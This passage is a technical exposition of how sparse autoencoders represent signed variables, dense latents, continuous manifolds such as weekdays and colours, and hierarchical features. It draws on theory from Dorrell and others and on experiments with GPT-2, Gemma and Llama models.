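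Sparsity can even reverse the results for the two data sets. Hu and Huang's criterion for signed codes, which limits L1 and minimizes volume, recovers temperature and size from the cross because the scattering condition that Poe and colleagues restate holds there. The condition fails for the four corners, where s₁ + s₂ and s₁ − s₂ are each zero on half of the inputs although the true sources are never zero, so the criterion selects the mixtures.

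An idealized SAE combines nonnegative codes with an L1 penalty and can choose any such code for each input. Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 latents on cross-shaped data and found that only four were ever active, one for each arm. In the temperature example, these would be separate latents for hot, cold, large and small. With atoms of length 1, this code has an average L1 norm of 1, compared with 1.41 for the rotated code and 2 for a code with one shifted latent per source. An affine encoder cannot produce the four-latent code, because each latent has to stay at zero along three arms and rise along the fourth.

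According to Dorrell's analysis, a dictionary with one latent per source can be stable for the four corners, because range-independent sources satisfy the condition for a local optimum. But if there are extra latents and reconstruction is exact, the code with the lowest average L1 has one latent for every ray of data around the bias. These latents, such as "hot and large" and "hot and small", combine the two variables. The average L1 is then 1.41, compared with 2 for one latent per source.

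| Data | Nonnegative code, L2 cost, no ReLU | Signed code, L1 limit, smallest volume | Nonnegative code, L1 cost, free choice of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four corners | one latent per source | mixtures of the sources | one latent per corner, if there are enough |
| Cross | mixtures of the sources | one latent per source | two latents per source |

The first and last columns both impose nonnegativity, but their results differ on both data sets, so the constraint alone does not determine whether signed sources are recovered one by one. The last column is the better guide for an SAE, although a trained encoder may not produce the ideal code.

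## When is one signed variable split into two features?

When the code was nonnegative, freely chosen and subject to an L1 penalty, each source in the cross-shaped data had two latents. A signed source can also have only one latent, depending on how often it takes each of its values. Dorrell completely solves the single-source case.

### The median rule

Let each activation be a single number x, such as a temperature score. An atom of length 1 must then be +1 or −1. To reconstruct x exactly, the code has to cover the distance from the bias b to x, and the cheapest way is one latent with the value |x − b|. The average L1 norm is therefore

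mean |x − b|

and the b that minimizes it is the median of the data. Moving b slightly to the right brings it closer to every data point on its right and takes it equally far from every point on its left. The move pays off as long as more than half of the data lie to the right.

If more than half of the data share the lowest value, that value is the median and no data lie below it, so one latent with the atom +1 is enough. Similarly, if more than half share the highest value, one latent with the atom −1 is enough. If neither extreme value accounts for half of the data, some data lie on each side of the median, and the dictionary needs an antipodal pair.

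A signed variable never needs a third latent. Dorrell considered whether a distant cluster of very large values might warrant one, but its atom would again have to be +1 or −1, so it would not lower the total L1. Duplicating a latent would not raise the total L1, since the two copies can split the activation between them. Even so, when Dorrell optimized ten latents on a single variable, only two ended up active.

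An ordinary SAE encoder can compute the ideal codes, ReLU(x − b) and ReLU(b − x), in one step, so there is no encoder gap here.

### The more common side gets no latent

Suppose a source is −1 (cold) on 60% of tokens and +1 (hot) on 40%. With the bias at −1, cold tokens need no code and hot tokens need a code of 2, so the average L1 is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. With the bias at 0, every token needs a code of 1 from one of two latents, so the average L1 is 1.0. The dictionary with the lower average L1 therefore represents the source with a single "hot" latent. If 60% of tokens are hot instead, it uses a single "cold" latent.

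The model can be the same in both cases, with the same direction and the same two values, and only the SAE's training text differs. An SAE trained mostly on favourable reviews might have a latent only for negative sentiment, while one trained on complaints might have a latent only for positive sentiment. So a missing "cold" latent isn't evidence that the model fails to represent cold. Zhu and colleagues also warn that nonnegative codes may split a two-sided concept or lose one side of it.

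Adding a neutral value of 0 gives more possibilities:

| Cold / neutral / hot (% of tokens) | Best bias | Latents | Average L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 0 / 40 | cold | one, for hot | 0.8 |
| 40 / 0 / 60 | hot | one, for cold | 0.8 |
| 60 / 10 / 30 | cold | one, at 1 for neutral and 2 for hot | 0.7 |
| 30 / 40 / 30 | neutral | one for hot, one for cold | 0.6 |
| 5 / 90 / 5 | neutral | one for hot, one for cold | 0.1 |

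Dorrell states the threshold in terms of sparsity, which he defines as the share of data at the variable's lowest value. A variable gets one latent if it is above its lowest value less than half the time. This fits concepts that are either absent or present to some degree, because their neutral value is also their lowest. A signed source has its neutral value in the middle, so it can be neutral on 90% of tokens and still need two latents.

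The position of the bias also changes what an ablation does. Researchers often test a latent by setting it to zero and seeing how the model's output changes. In the first row of the table, a hot token is the bias of −1 plus a code of 2, so zeroing the latent to remove "hot" leaves −1, which represents "cold". In the last two rows, zeroing the latent leaves a neutral token and moves the activation only half as far.

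### A larger penalty

So far the sparsity penalty has been small enough for the reconstruction to be exact. Dorrell's full objective is the squared error plus 2λ times the L1 norm. For a token at distance d from the bias, the best code is again the shifted ReLU, max(d − λ, 0). The cost of that token is

- d², if d is at most λ
- 2λd − λ², if d is larger.

This is the Huber function from robust statistics. As λ grows, the best bias moves from the median towards the mean.

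With 60% cold tokens and λ = 0.3, the best bias is −0.8. Cold tokens activate no latent and have an error of 0.2. Hot tokens get a code of 1.5, which gives a reconstruction of 0.7 when added to the bias and leaves an error of 0.3.

A "cold" latent could reduce the error of 0.2, but it would raise the penalty by more than it lowered the squared error. Using a small amount a of a new latent on a token with error r lowers the squared error by about 2ra and raises the penalty by 2λa, so it reduces the total loss only if r is greater than λ. If a share q of tokens has the lowest value, their error is λ(1 − q)/q. This is less than λ exactly when q is above one half, so the threshold is the same as before if λ is small compared with the gaps between values.

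### Two axes and the geometric median

In more dimensions, if there are enough latents, the ideal code has one latent for each direction from the bias b in which there is data. The code for x then has an L1 norm of ‖x − b‖, and by the triangle inequality no combination of unit-length atoms that reconstructs x has a smaller one. The best bias for exact reconstruction is therefore the geometric median, the point with the smallest average distance to the data.

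The geometric median of a cross with four equally common arms is its centre, which is why Dorrell's simulation ended up with one active latent per arm.

Unequal base rates have an effect in two dimensions that they cannot have in one. With the four inputs hot (1, 0), cold (−1, 0), large (0, 1) and small (0, −1), the bias moves from the centre towards cold as cold becomes more common and the other three stay equally frequent. It reaches cold when cold makes up about 45% of inputs. The threshold is below one half because the pulls of the large and small inputs on the bias partly cancel.

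From then on there are three latents. The one for hot still has the atom (1, 0), but the atoms for large and small are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Adding the "large" atom to an activation to steer the model would raise the temperature as much as the size. The two source directions are perpendicular, so the tilt comes entirely from the position of the bias.

Neutral inputs at (0, 0) can prevent this. The bias stays at the centre as long as the share of neutral inputs is at least

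√((hot − cold)² + (large − small)²)

where each word stands for the share of that input. If large and small are equally common, 10% neutral inputs are enough to balance a ten-point lead of cold over hot. Sources that are usually neutral therefore tend to get clean antipodal pairs, while sources that are rarely neutral are more likely to lose a side or get tilted atoms.

### ON and OFF cells in the retina

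Neurons face a similar constraint, since their firing rates cannot be negative. In the retina, ON cells respond when light increases and OFF cells when it decreases, so two channels carry one variable. *Convex Efficient Coding* works out when this arrangement saves energy. In its model, neurons can respond to a variable I in any nonnegative way, as long as a weighted sum of their activity plus a bias equals I. The cost is the average squared activity plus λ times the squared readout weights. For a variable that is never negative, a single channel is best if

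Prob(I = 0) > ⟨I⟩² / ⟨I²⟩

where the angle brackets denote averages.

A short calculation explains the formula. A channel that carries a signal u with readout weight w has activity u/w, so it adds ⟨u²⟩/w² + λw² to the objective. The minimum of this sum over w is 2√λ √⟨u²⟩, where √⟨u²⟩ is the root mean square of the signal. We now start with a single ON channel and raise the bias from 0 to a small δ.

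- The ON channel carries I − δ instead of I, which lowers its root mean square by about δ⟨I⟩/√⟨I²⟩.
- An OFF channel has to carry δ whenever I = 0, and its root mean square is δ√Prob(I = 0).

Splitting is worthwhile if the saving is larger than the new cost, and squaring both gives the threshold.

Under the L1 cost, the threshold is always one half. Under the L2 cost, it depends on the nonzero values of I and never exceeds one half. It equals one half if I has only one nonzero value, and one third if the nonzero values follow an exponential distribution. In the exponential case, a variable that is zero 40% of the time would get one channel under the L2 cost and an antipodal pair under the L1 cost.

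Both penalties favour splitting variables that are rarely at their lowest value. *Convex Efficient Coding* uses this to explain why dense codes in the retina have ON and OFF channels while sparse codes in the cortex do not. In its simulations, adding zeros to the data narrowed the range of the OFF neurons until they disappeared at the predicted threshold. This model can encode one variable in two channels, so a pair of SAE latents need not correspond to two concepts either.

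### Dense latents come in opposite pairs

Some latents in SAEs trained on language models are active surprisingly often. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) examined latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens, typically 10% to 50%. Most of its analysis uses Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's language model Gemma 2 2B. An earlier workshop paper, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* (Stolfo, Wu and Sachan, 2025), reported that such latents form nearly antipodal pairs, and that each pair reconstructs one direction.

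Sun and colleagues measure the pairing by comparing each latent with every other latent. They multiply the cosine similarity of the two encoder vectors by that of the two atoms, and keep the highest product. Two opposite latents score close to 1 because both similarities are close to −1. Two identical latents would also score 1, but in a separate check, scores approached 1 only for opposite latents. Most latents that were active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The same trend appeared in GPT-2 and Gemma, in several layers, and in both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

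Rarely active latents generally had lower scores. Under the median rule, a signed source that is usually neutral should also produce an antipodal pair, so the low scores suggest that few sparse concepts lie on a line with a clear opposite. Tilted atoms could also lower the scores. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a reason for caution about opposites in general, because judges in its blinded audit of SAEs with signed codes and several baselines rarely found opposite meanings they could name on the two sides of a latent.

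*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper, reports that the two latents in a pair are never active together, which is another of the theory's predictions.

Dorrell also points out that the median leaves at most half of the data on either side, which would explain why dense latents are active on no more than 50% of tokens. This is weaker evidence than the pairing, because Sun and colleagues mention earlier reports of latents active on more than 50% of tokens, and their own SAEs do not use an L1 penalty. JumpReLU SAEs usually penalize L0, so the best bias is near the most common value rather than the median. If 40% of tokens share the lowest value and the rest are spread over a wide range, an L0 penalty favours one latent that is active on 60% of tokens, while an L1 penalty favours an antipodal pair.

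### Separating the direction from the split

Dense latents appear to reflect structure in the activations rather than a defect of training. Sun and colleagues trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, found the subspace that its dense latents span, and removed that subspace from the activations. A new SAE trained on what remained had far fewer dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents did not have this effect. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

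The dense directions are therefore a property of the model's activations. The control probably removed less variance than the main test, so we can't tell from this experiment whether these directions are special beyond being large and nearly always active.

*Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, by Deng, Jin and colleagues, provides better evidence that the model needs them. The team placed a small linear path beside the SAE that could reconstruct 24 dimensions of the activation without any sparsity. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, this reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. Removing the part that the linear path had absorbed raised the model's prediction loss to about 7.5 times its normal value, while removing the 24 directions of greatest variance raised it to 2.8 times.

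The split of each direction into two latents has a different cause, the sign constraint. Dorrell reports that Sun and colleagues found that the antipodal pairs disappear when the SAE uses AbsTopK, the signed counterpart of TopK. Both limit the number of active latents in the same way, so the comparison isolates the effect of the sign constraint. For example, a direction that needed two latents, each active on 30% of tokens, would need only one signed latent active on 60%. The linear path in the experiment by Deng and colleagues also carries signed values, but it removes the sparsity constraint too, so that result cannot separate the effects of sign and sparsity.

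Neither explanation accounts for the exact directions of the atoms. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* finds that SAEs trained from different random starting points learn the same dense subspace but different latents within it. Sun and colleagues suggest that many sets of axes can reconstruct this subspace about equally well, because dense latents are so often active together. If so, an antipodal pair is reliable evidence that its line lies in the dense subspace, but not that the model uses that particular line as a variable.

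### What the pairs track

Sun and colleagues sort the dense latents they can explain into six groups, which cover less than half of the total.

- **Position:** how far a token is from the start of its sentence, its paragraph or the whole text.
- **Context:** which of two topics or entities a passage is currently about.
- **Entropy:** directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts, some of which affect how uncertain the prediction is.
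- **Letters:** whether the next token is likely to start with a particular letter. These latents are dense only at the end of the model.
- **Word class:** whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb, as opposed to a word such as "the" or "in".
- **Largest variance:** one pair reconstructs most of the first principal component, and has no obvious meaning.

In several of these groups, the two latents are easier to interpret together than separately. To find position latents, Sun and colleagues used the signed projection of the activation onto each atom instead of the latent's own activity, because they expected the whole direction to encode position, not only the part above the latent's threshold. For one of the entropy pairs, the latents' combined activity correlates strongly with the entropy of the model's output. Removing this pair's directions lowers the entropy, but by much less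 if the researchers hold fixed the scaling factor that the model uses to normalize its activations, so the model seems to control its uncertainty partly through that scaling.

The context pairs are harder to label. In one text, the first latent of a pair was active on facts about a casino and the second on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two latents distinguished healthcare from a press conference. To test whether the direction affects what the model writes, Sun and colleagues steered it towards each side and asked another language model to judge which side the resulting text resembled. For the 11 pairs that steered best, the judge was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases when its examples came from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. The direction may therefore track the current topic without either side having a fixed meaning, although Sun and colleagues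 cannot rule out a general property that is hard to describe.

Position is a simpler case. The signed projection shows a single quantity that changes along the text, but someone who labels the two latents separately might report one feature for the beginning and another for the rest. The point where activity switches from one latent to the other depends on the SAE's bias and thresholds.

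## What happens to continuous variables such as dates and colours?

A signed source moves back and forth along a line, so a nonnegative dictionary never needs more than two latents for it. Other variables trace out curves or surfaces in activation space, which *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) calls representation manifolds. If a model maps the values of a concept to activations continuously, and never maps two values to the same point, an interval of values becomes a curve and a circle of values becomes a loop. The curve or loop may bend through more dimensions than the concept has. A dictionary can then cover the shape by tiling, with many latents each active on a small stretch of it.

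### Curves and surfaces in activations

Bhalla and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B sets of sentences that differed mainly in one quantity, and recorded the last token's activation at layer 19. Temperatures and ages lay along lines, weekdays around a circle and years along a helix. Colours formed a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it. When the researchers shifted an activation step by step from the average for one value to the average for the next, the probabilities of words such as "chilly" and "warm" changed smoothly. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) cites earlier work that found a similar geometry for numbers in three language models, where integers lay on a helix with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100.

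A linear probe, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of the activation's entries, can accurately recover a variable that the model represents along a curve. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters since the last line break. A linear probe recovered this count with an R² of 0.985, but the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 follow a twisting curve, and six dimensions are needed to capture 95% of their variance. Within those six dimensions, replacing the activation with the average for a different count changed where the model broke the line.

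Models may not represent weekdays as a continuous variable. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, fitted a closed curve, or ring, through the seven weekdays' average activations in Llama-3.1-8B and tested whether the points between days represent anything. Moving an activation along the ring at an early layer changed the model's output in seven steps, with little change near each day. Moving it halfway to the next day shifted the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move off the ring, in the direction that separates late from early times, shifted the prediction by one to two hours. In sentences that expressed doubt between two days, activations moved towards the centre of the ring rather than along it.

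*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found smooth changes along the weekday ring. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to steering at a layer close to the output. They did not test colour, which varies continuously in the world. Seven latents, one for each day, may be an accurate description of weekdays rather than fragments of a ring.

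### The cost of coding a circle

Suppose activations cover the unit circle evenly, with the bias at its centre, and m atoms of length 1 point in evenly spaced directions. The cheapest nonnegative code for a point uses the two atoms on either side of it. If the angle between those atoms is δ = 2π/m and the point lies at an angle φ from the first, the weights are sin(δ − φ)/sin δ and sin φ/sin δ. They add up to

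cos(φ − δ/2) / cos(δ/2)

This L1 norm is 1 at each atom and highest halfway between two atoms. Its average over φ from 0 to δ is

tan(π/m) / (π/m)

A signed atom also covers the opposite side of the circle. If m signed atoms are spread evenly over half the circle, they and their opposites point in 2m evenly spaced directions. The m signed atoms therefore behave like 2m nonnegative atoms, with the same L1 norm.

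| Atoms | Average L1, nonnegative codes | Average L1, signed codes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.65 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 1.27 | 1.055 |
| 8 | 1.055 | 1.013 |
| 24 | 1.006 | 1.001 |

Both columns fall towards 1 as atoms are added, so an L1 penalty favours tiling whether or not codes can be negative. Reaching the same L1 penalty takes twice as many latents when codes must be nonnegative.

An L0 limit favours tiling for a different reason. With three or more nonnegative atoms, an exact code uses two latents at almost every point, so adding atoms does not lower L0. But it does reduce the error of a code that uses only one latent per point. The average squared error of such a code is 18% of the activation's squared length with 4 atoms, 5% with 8 and 0.6% with 24.

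The factor of two applies only if the data include opposite points. If twelve months were evenly spaced around a circle, representing each with one active latent would take twelve atoms with nonnegative latents but only six with signed latents, since opposite months such as January and July could share a latent with opposite signs. Seven evenly spaced weekdays need seven atoms either way, because no day lies opposite another.

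### Localized codes without an L1 penalty

Neuroscientists also arrived at tiling while studying why some neurons respond only to a small range of stimuli, as place cells in a rodent's hippocampus respond to one location. In *Manifold-tiling Localized Receptive Fields are Optimal in Similarity-preserving Neural Networks*, Sengupta, Pehlevan and colleagues (2018) showed that, for data on symmetric shapes, such responses are optimal in networks that have nonnegative activity and preserve the similarity between inputs.

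Pehlevan and Chklovskii (2019), in *Neuroscience-inspired online unsupervised learning algorithms*, explain the result with a simplified objective that has no explicit sparsity penalty. For inputs x_t and codes y_t, the aim is to minimize

Σ (τ − x_t·x_t′)(y_t·y_t′), with y_t ≥ 0 and ‖y_t‖ ≤ 1

where the sum runs over all pairs of inputs and τ is a similarity threshold. Pairs that are more similar than τ get similar codes, while less similar pairs get codes whose inner product is as small as possible. For nonnegative codes the smallest possible value is zero, which two inputs reach only if they share no active latent. On a circle, with an unlimited number of latents, the optimal response of each latent is a truncated cosine, which peaks at one angle and falls to zero on both sides. *Flexible Online Representation Learning Based on Similarity Matching* (2026) trained a related network on rings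 and obtained localized responses even when the inputs were unevenly spaced.

If codes could be negative, the best code for the circle would be the input's two coordinates, cos θ and sin θ, or a rotation of them, with no tiling. This seems to conflict with the circle calculation, in which signed codes were also tiled.

The threshold resolves the conflict because it acts as a sparsity penalty when codes are nonnegative. Its term in the objective, τ Σ y_t·y_t′, equals τ times the sum, over all latents, of the square of each latent's total activity. Dorrell shows that one can rewrite an SAE's L1 penalty to include this same quantity and a penalty on the atoms' squared lengths.

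Setting τ to zero isolates the effect of nonnegativity. The best response is then the positive half of a cosine, so each latent is active on half the circle, and four latents in two antipodal pairs are enough to reach the optimum. Raising τ narrows the responses, so that each latent is active on a third of the circle at τ ≈ 0.45 and on a sixth at τ ≈ 0.84. Nonnegativity alone therefore produces sign splitting, and the activity penalty produces the finer tiles.

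### How far tiling goes

With enough latents, the ideal dictionary has one atom for each ray from the bias that contains data, and data on a circle around the bias lie on infinitely many such rays. According to Dorrell's analysis, a new latent lowers the loss as long as some reconstruction error exceeds λ. On the circle, a point exactly on an atom has an error of λ and every other point has a larger error, so adding a latent lowers the loss no matter how many there already are.

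Latents can tile even a straight line if the line doesn't pass through the bias. Suppose temperature activations lie at (1, y), with y between −1 and 1, and the bias is at (0, 0) because most tokens are unrelated to temperature. Two atoms pointing to the ends of the line reconstruct every point exactly, with an L1 norm of 1.41. Adding an atom at (1, 0) lowers the average to 1.21, and using one atom per ray lowers it to 1.15. In this limit, allowing signed codes would save no latents because no two rays are opposite, so the tiling comes entirely from the sparsity penalty.

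In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. With 4, 8 and 24 latents, each latent was active on its own arc, and the loss kept falling slightly until the SAE had dozens of latents. They worry that an SAE might use its latents to tile common manifolds instead of learning rarer features.

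They analyse this as a problem of allocating N latents. The i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and giving it n latents reduces its loss to n^−β. In the best allocation, one more latent would help every feature equally, which makes the number of latents for feature i proportional to

i^−(1+α)/(1+β)

If α is less than β, the number of features that get a latent grows in proportion to N. If α is greater than β, most of the latents go to the most common features however large the SAE is, and the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). In a simulation with α = 0.5, one slowly improving manifold and many simple features, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

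A circle should not cause this problem. Its average L1 exceeds 1 by about 3.3/m², so β is 2 for ideal codes. For a curved surface of d dimensions, β is 2/d, so with α = 0.5 the problem would arise only above four dimensions. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs have this problem, because the true values of α and β are unknown.

The character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku are a reassuring example. Gurnee and colleagues used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, with 10 million latents, and found only ten that tracked the count. Two or three were active at a time, and the latents for higher counts covered wider ranges. The ten atoms closely reconstructed the average activations for all 150 counts, with slight kinks near each atom. Even so, the researchers use the term "complexity tax" for having to interpret many small pieces when a single variable would do.

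### How the encoder shapes the tiles

A latent's receptive field is the set of inputs on which it is active. For a ReLU latent this is a half-space, and Hindupur and colleagues show that the same holds for JumpReLU. A half-space that excludes a circle's centre cuts off an arc, so a ReLU encoder can tile the circle with such arcs.

Tiling a continuous variable with latents becomes harder when activations vary in length as well as direction. A latent whose boundary lies 0.4 from the centre is active within 37° of its preferred direction at a radius of 0.5, but within 78° at a radius of 2. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points with radii between 0.5 and 2 and found no tiling: the loss soon stopped improving. The circle calculation applies at every radius, so ideal codes would still benefit from more atoms. The encoder's fixed boundaries are therefore a likely cause of this plateau. Real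 manifolds may well vary in radius too. In Gupta and colleagues' weekday experiments, activations were on average 21% to 27% closer to the ring's centre when a sentence was evenly split between two days than when the day was certain.

A TopK encoder keeps only the k most active latents, so each latent's receptive field depends on the others. Hindupur and colleagues describe this field as a union of hyperpyramids, regions that widen with distance from a point. Without encoder biases, the ranking of latents depends only on the input's direction, so the encoder can select the same latents whatever the input's length.

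To test these differences, they trained several SAEs on clusters of points in the plane. Some clusters were far enough from the origin for a straight line to separate them from the rest, and others were too close. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had a perfect F1 score of 1 for a far cluster, but never scored above 0.5 for a near one. Their own SAE, SpaDE, scored 1 on both. It compares each activation with a set of learned points, called prototypes, and gives the closest ones positive weights that add up to 1. All of these SAEs have nonnegative codes, so the sign constraint does not explain why their scores differ.

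SpaDE's local tiles are a drawback when several concepts are present at once. Bhalla and colleagues prove that its prototypes then represent whole combinations, such as a particular day with a particular colour, and cannot lie close to either concept's own manifold. An ordinary SAE avoids this because it adds contributions from separate atoms. On Llama-3.1-8B, SpaDE explained about 62% of the variance, compared with at least 84% for the ordinary SAEs.

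### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold:

- **Capture:** one small group of latents reconstructs every point.
- **Shattering:** separate groups of latents reconstruct different stretches, with almost no overlap.
- **Dilution:** the groups overlap heavily, but no small group is enough for the whole manifold.

A group of latents captures a manifold only if it has at most k latents, where k is the dimension of the flat space that contains the manifold (k = 2 for a circle). The recovery theorem assumes that k atoms span this space, that the dictionary's coherence is below 1/(2k − 1), and that the reconstruction error is small. Under these assumptions, an idealized sparse-coding procedure captures the manifold with an error proportional to the reconstruction error.

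The proof allows negative weights when it writes each point as a combination of the k atoms, but nonnegative codes can reach only the cone of those atoms. For a circle centred on the bias, two perpendicular atoms explain 100% of the variance with signed codes and 50% with nonnegative ones. No pair of atoms explains more than 75% with nonnegative codes.

Capturing a manifold that surrounds the bias in all k dimensions takes at least k + 1 atoms with nonnegative coefficients, or 2k if the atoms form antipodal pairs. No such group can meet the theorem's coherence condition, because k + 1 atoms in k dimensions have a coherence of at least 1/k. A criterion suited to SAEs would require the group's cone, rather than its span, to contain the manifold, and would allow a larger group.

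Nonnegative and signed codes can need the same number of atoms when the manifold lies to one side of the bias. If every mention of a weekday also moves the activation in one shared direction, the ring of weekdays sits above the bias and spans three dimensions. Signed codes then need three atoms, and three can also be enough with nonnegative coefficients.

To test the theory, Bhalla and colleagues built 48 manifolds of eight types, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments, and placed them in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of points from four of the manifolds, plus a little noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and between 3 and 25 active at a time. To measure capture, they selected a few atoms for each manifold and calculated how much of its variance those atoms and their codes explained. The score peaked at about four active latents, because the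 SAE shattered the manifolds with fewer and diluted them with more.

The scoring method puts nonnegative codes at a disadvantage. All 48 manifolds were centred at zero, so k atoms with nonnegative codes could not capture them. The method also selects atoms one at a time, and removes everything along the chosen atom's line before selecting the next. Once it has chosen one atom of an antipodal pair, the other appears to explain nothing, so the method has no basis for selecting it. An SAE that represented a sphere perfectly with three antipodal pairs would therefore score only 50% with three atoms.

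Bhalla and colleagues applied the same method to five types of SAE trained on Llama-3.1-8B: ReLU with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK (which sets the average number of active latents across a batch) and Matryoshka (which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size). The SAEs had 32,768 or 65,536 latents. The variance explained kept rising well after the number of selected latents exceeded the manifold's dimension, which the team interprets as dilution. Some of this rise could come from antipodal partners that the method picks late. The individual latents provide separate evidence of tiling, since many were active only on part of a manifold. On the manifold for years, some latents responded to the last digit, so they were active for one year in every ten, while others responded to the decade.

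Different SAEs learned different latents, but the latents jointly encoded a similar geometry for a given manifold. This suggests that the manifold is a more reliable finding than any particular tile. All five types of SAE have nonnegative codes, so the experiment cannot show how much of the fragmentation would remain with signed codes.

### Finding the latents that belong together

Latents that tile the same manifold need not have similar atoms, so Bhalla and colleagues group them by when they are active. They set s_i to 1 if latent i is active and to −1 if it is not, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

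p(s) ∝ exp( Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i )

The first sum runs over pairs of latents. The h_i terms account for how often each latent is active, and the coupling J_ij measures the direct link between two latents after controlling for the others. Latents that capture a manifold together tend to have positive couplings, while those that shatter it have negative ones because they are rarely active at the same time. Dilution produces both positive and negative couplings.

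In the synthetic data, the Ising couplings formed groups that matched the true manifolds most clearly when about 8 to 16 latents were active. On Llama-3.1-8B, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias from a BatchTopK SAE. It also found a group for uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text, which nobody had specified in advance. In a small comparison on weekdays, colours and temperature, with three latents for each, the couplings separated the concepts much better than cosine similarity between the atoms.

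A negative coupling alone is not evidence of a curve. An SAE can also split a signed source into an antipodal pair of latents, which are never active together and so look like a shattered manifold with two tiles. The atoms differ between the two cases, because those of a split source lie on a single line.

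## Does nonnegativity cause feature splitting and absorption?

SAEs also divide concepts that have neither two sides nor a continuous range, which is called feature splitting. In a small SAE, Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger SAE, they found separate latents for base64 digits, base64 letters and base64 that encodes ASCII text.

Feature absorption happens within a single SAE. For example, a latent may activate on words that start with S but not on "short", because another latent for the word "short" also supplies the first-letter information. Someone who trusted the label "starts with S" would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent the first letter of "short".

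Feature splitting and absorption both involve hierarchies, in which one concept occurs only together with a broader one. A sparsity penalty favors breaking up these hierarchies, independently of nonnegativity. It is natural to suspect nonnegativity because it also splits signed sources into two latents.

### A condition on latents that are off

Dorrell also asks which dictionaries can be local optima of the idealized SAE objective behind the median rule. One of the resulting conditions concerns the tokens on which a given latent d is off. Divide every latent's code by its average over the data and subtract 1. The normalized code is then −1 when a latent is off, and it averages zero. At a local optimum,

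−(cos θ_d1, cos θ_d2, …) ∈ conv{ normalized codes of tokens with z_d = 0 }

where cos θ_dj is the cosine between atoms d and j, and conv is the convex hull.

For a pair of latents, the hull is the interval spanned by latent j's normalized code while latent d is off, and this interval must contain −cos θ. Independent sparse sources easily meet this condition. For example, if latent j is active on 10% of tokens, always with the same strength, its normalized code is either −1 or 9. If both values occur while d is off, the interval contains every possible value of −cos θ.

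### Why "dog" and "labrador" cannot both survive

In Dorrell's example of a hierarchy, a "labrador" latent is active only when a "dog" latent is active. When "dog" is off, the normalized "labrador" code is therefore always −1. The interval shrinks to that point, which requires cos θ = 1, so two different atoms fail the condition at any angle.

A small change to the dictionary shows what goes wrong. Reduce the dog code by ε times the labrador code, and add ε times the dog atom to the labrador atom. The reconstruction stays the same. For each unit of labrador code, the L1 of the dog code falls by ε. The labrador atom grows longer by about ε cos θ, so rescaling it to length 1 raises its code by the same proportion. The net saving is

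ε(1 − cos θ)

per unit of labrador code, which is positive unless the atoms coincide.

Suppose that an ordinary dog has the activation (1, 0) and a labrador (1, 1), while tokens without a dog lie at (0, 0). With separate latents along the two axes, a labrador has an L1 of 2. After the change its L1 is

(1 − ε) + √(1 + ε²)

which keeps falling until ε = 1, where it is 1.41. The labrador atom is now (0.71, 0.71), and the dog latent is silent on labradors. This is absorption: the dog latent has become a latent for dogs other than labradors.

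The new dictionary is stable because the two latents are never active together. If labradors make up 2% of tokens, the normalized labrador code reaches 49 while "dog" is off, so the interval is wide again. Splitting achieves the same thing by giving every breed its own latent. For mutually exclusive categories, Dorrell shows that the condition holds exactly when, for every category k,

Σ q_j(1 − cos θ_kj) ≤ 1

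where the sum runs over the other categories, q_j is the share of tokens in category j, and some tokens belong to no category. Since 1 − cos θ is never more than 2, any set of angles will do if the categories together cover at most half of all tokens. Absorption is then a special case of splitting in which one category is "none of the others".

The "dog" atom is also impure in an SAE too small to have a labrador latent. A related condition on the reconstruction error forces the atom to tilt towards the labrador direction, even if the two source directions are perpendicular. A broad latent in a small SAE may therefore be no closer to the model's own concept than the narrow latents that replace it in a larger SAE.

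### Checks on GPT-2

Dorrell tested the condition on a ReLU SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small with text from OpenWebText. About 3,700 of the latents were each active on more than 0.5% of 65,024 tokens, and none of the 14 million ordered pairs of these latents violated the condition. Including rarer latents raised the number of pairs to 77 million, still with no violations. A non-exhaustive search over sets of up to 100 latents also found none.

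The pairwise test is lenient because a pair can pass if "labrador" is active without "dog" on a single token, so the result mainly rules out strict hierarchies. To show that violations are possible, Dorrell applied the same SAE to data it had not been trained on.

| Layer of GPT-2 | Violating pairs | Variance the SAE fails to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 146 | 77% |
| 6 | 22 | 47% |
| 7 | 0 | 30% |
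| 8 (training layer) | 0 | 14% |
| 9 | 0 | 25% |
| 10 | 3 | 138% |

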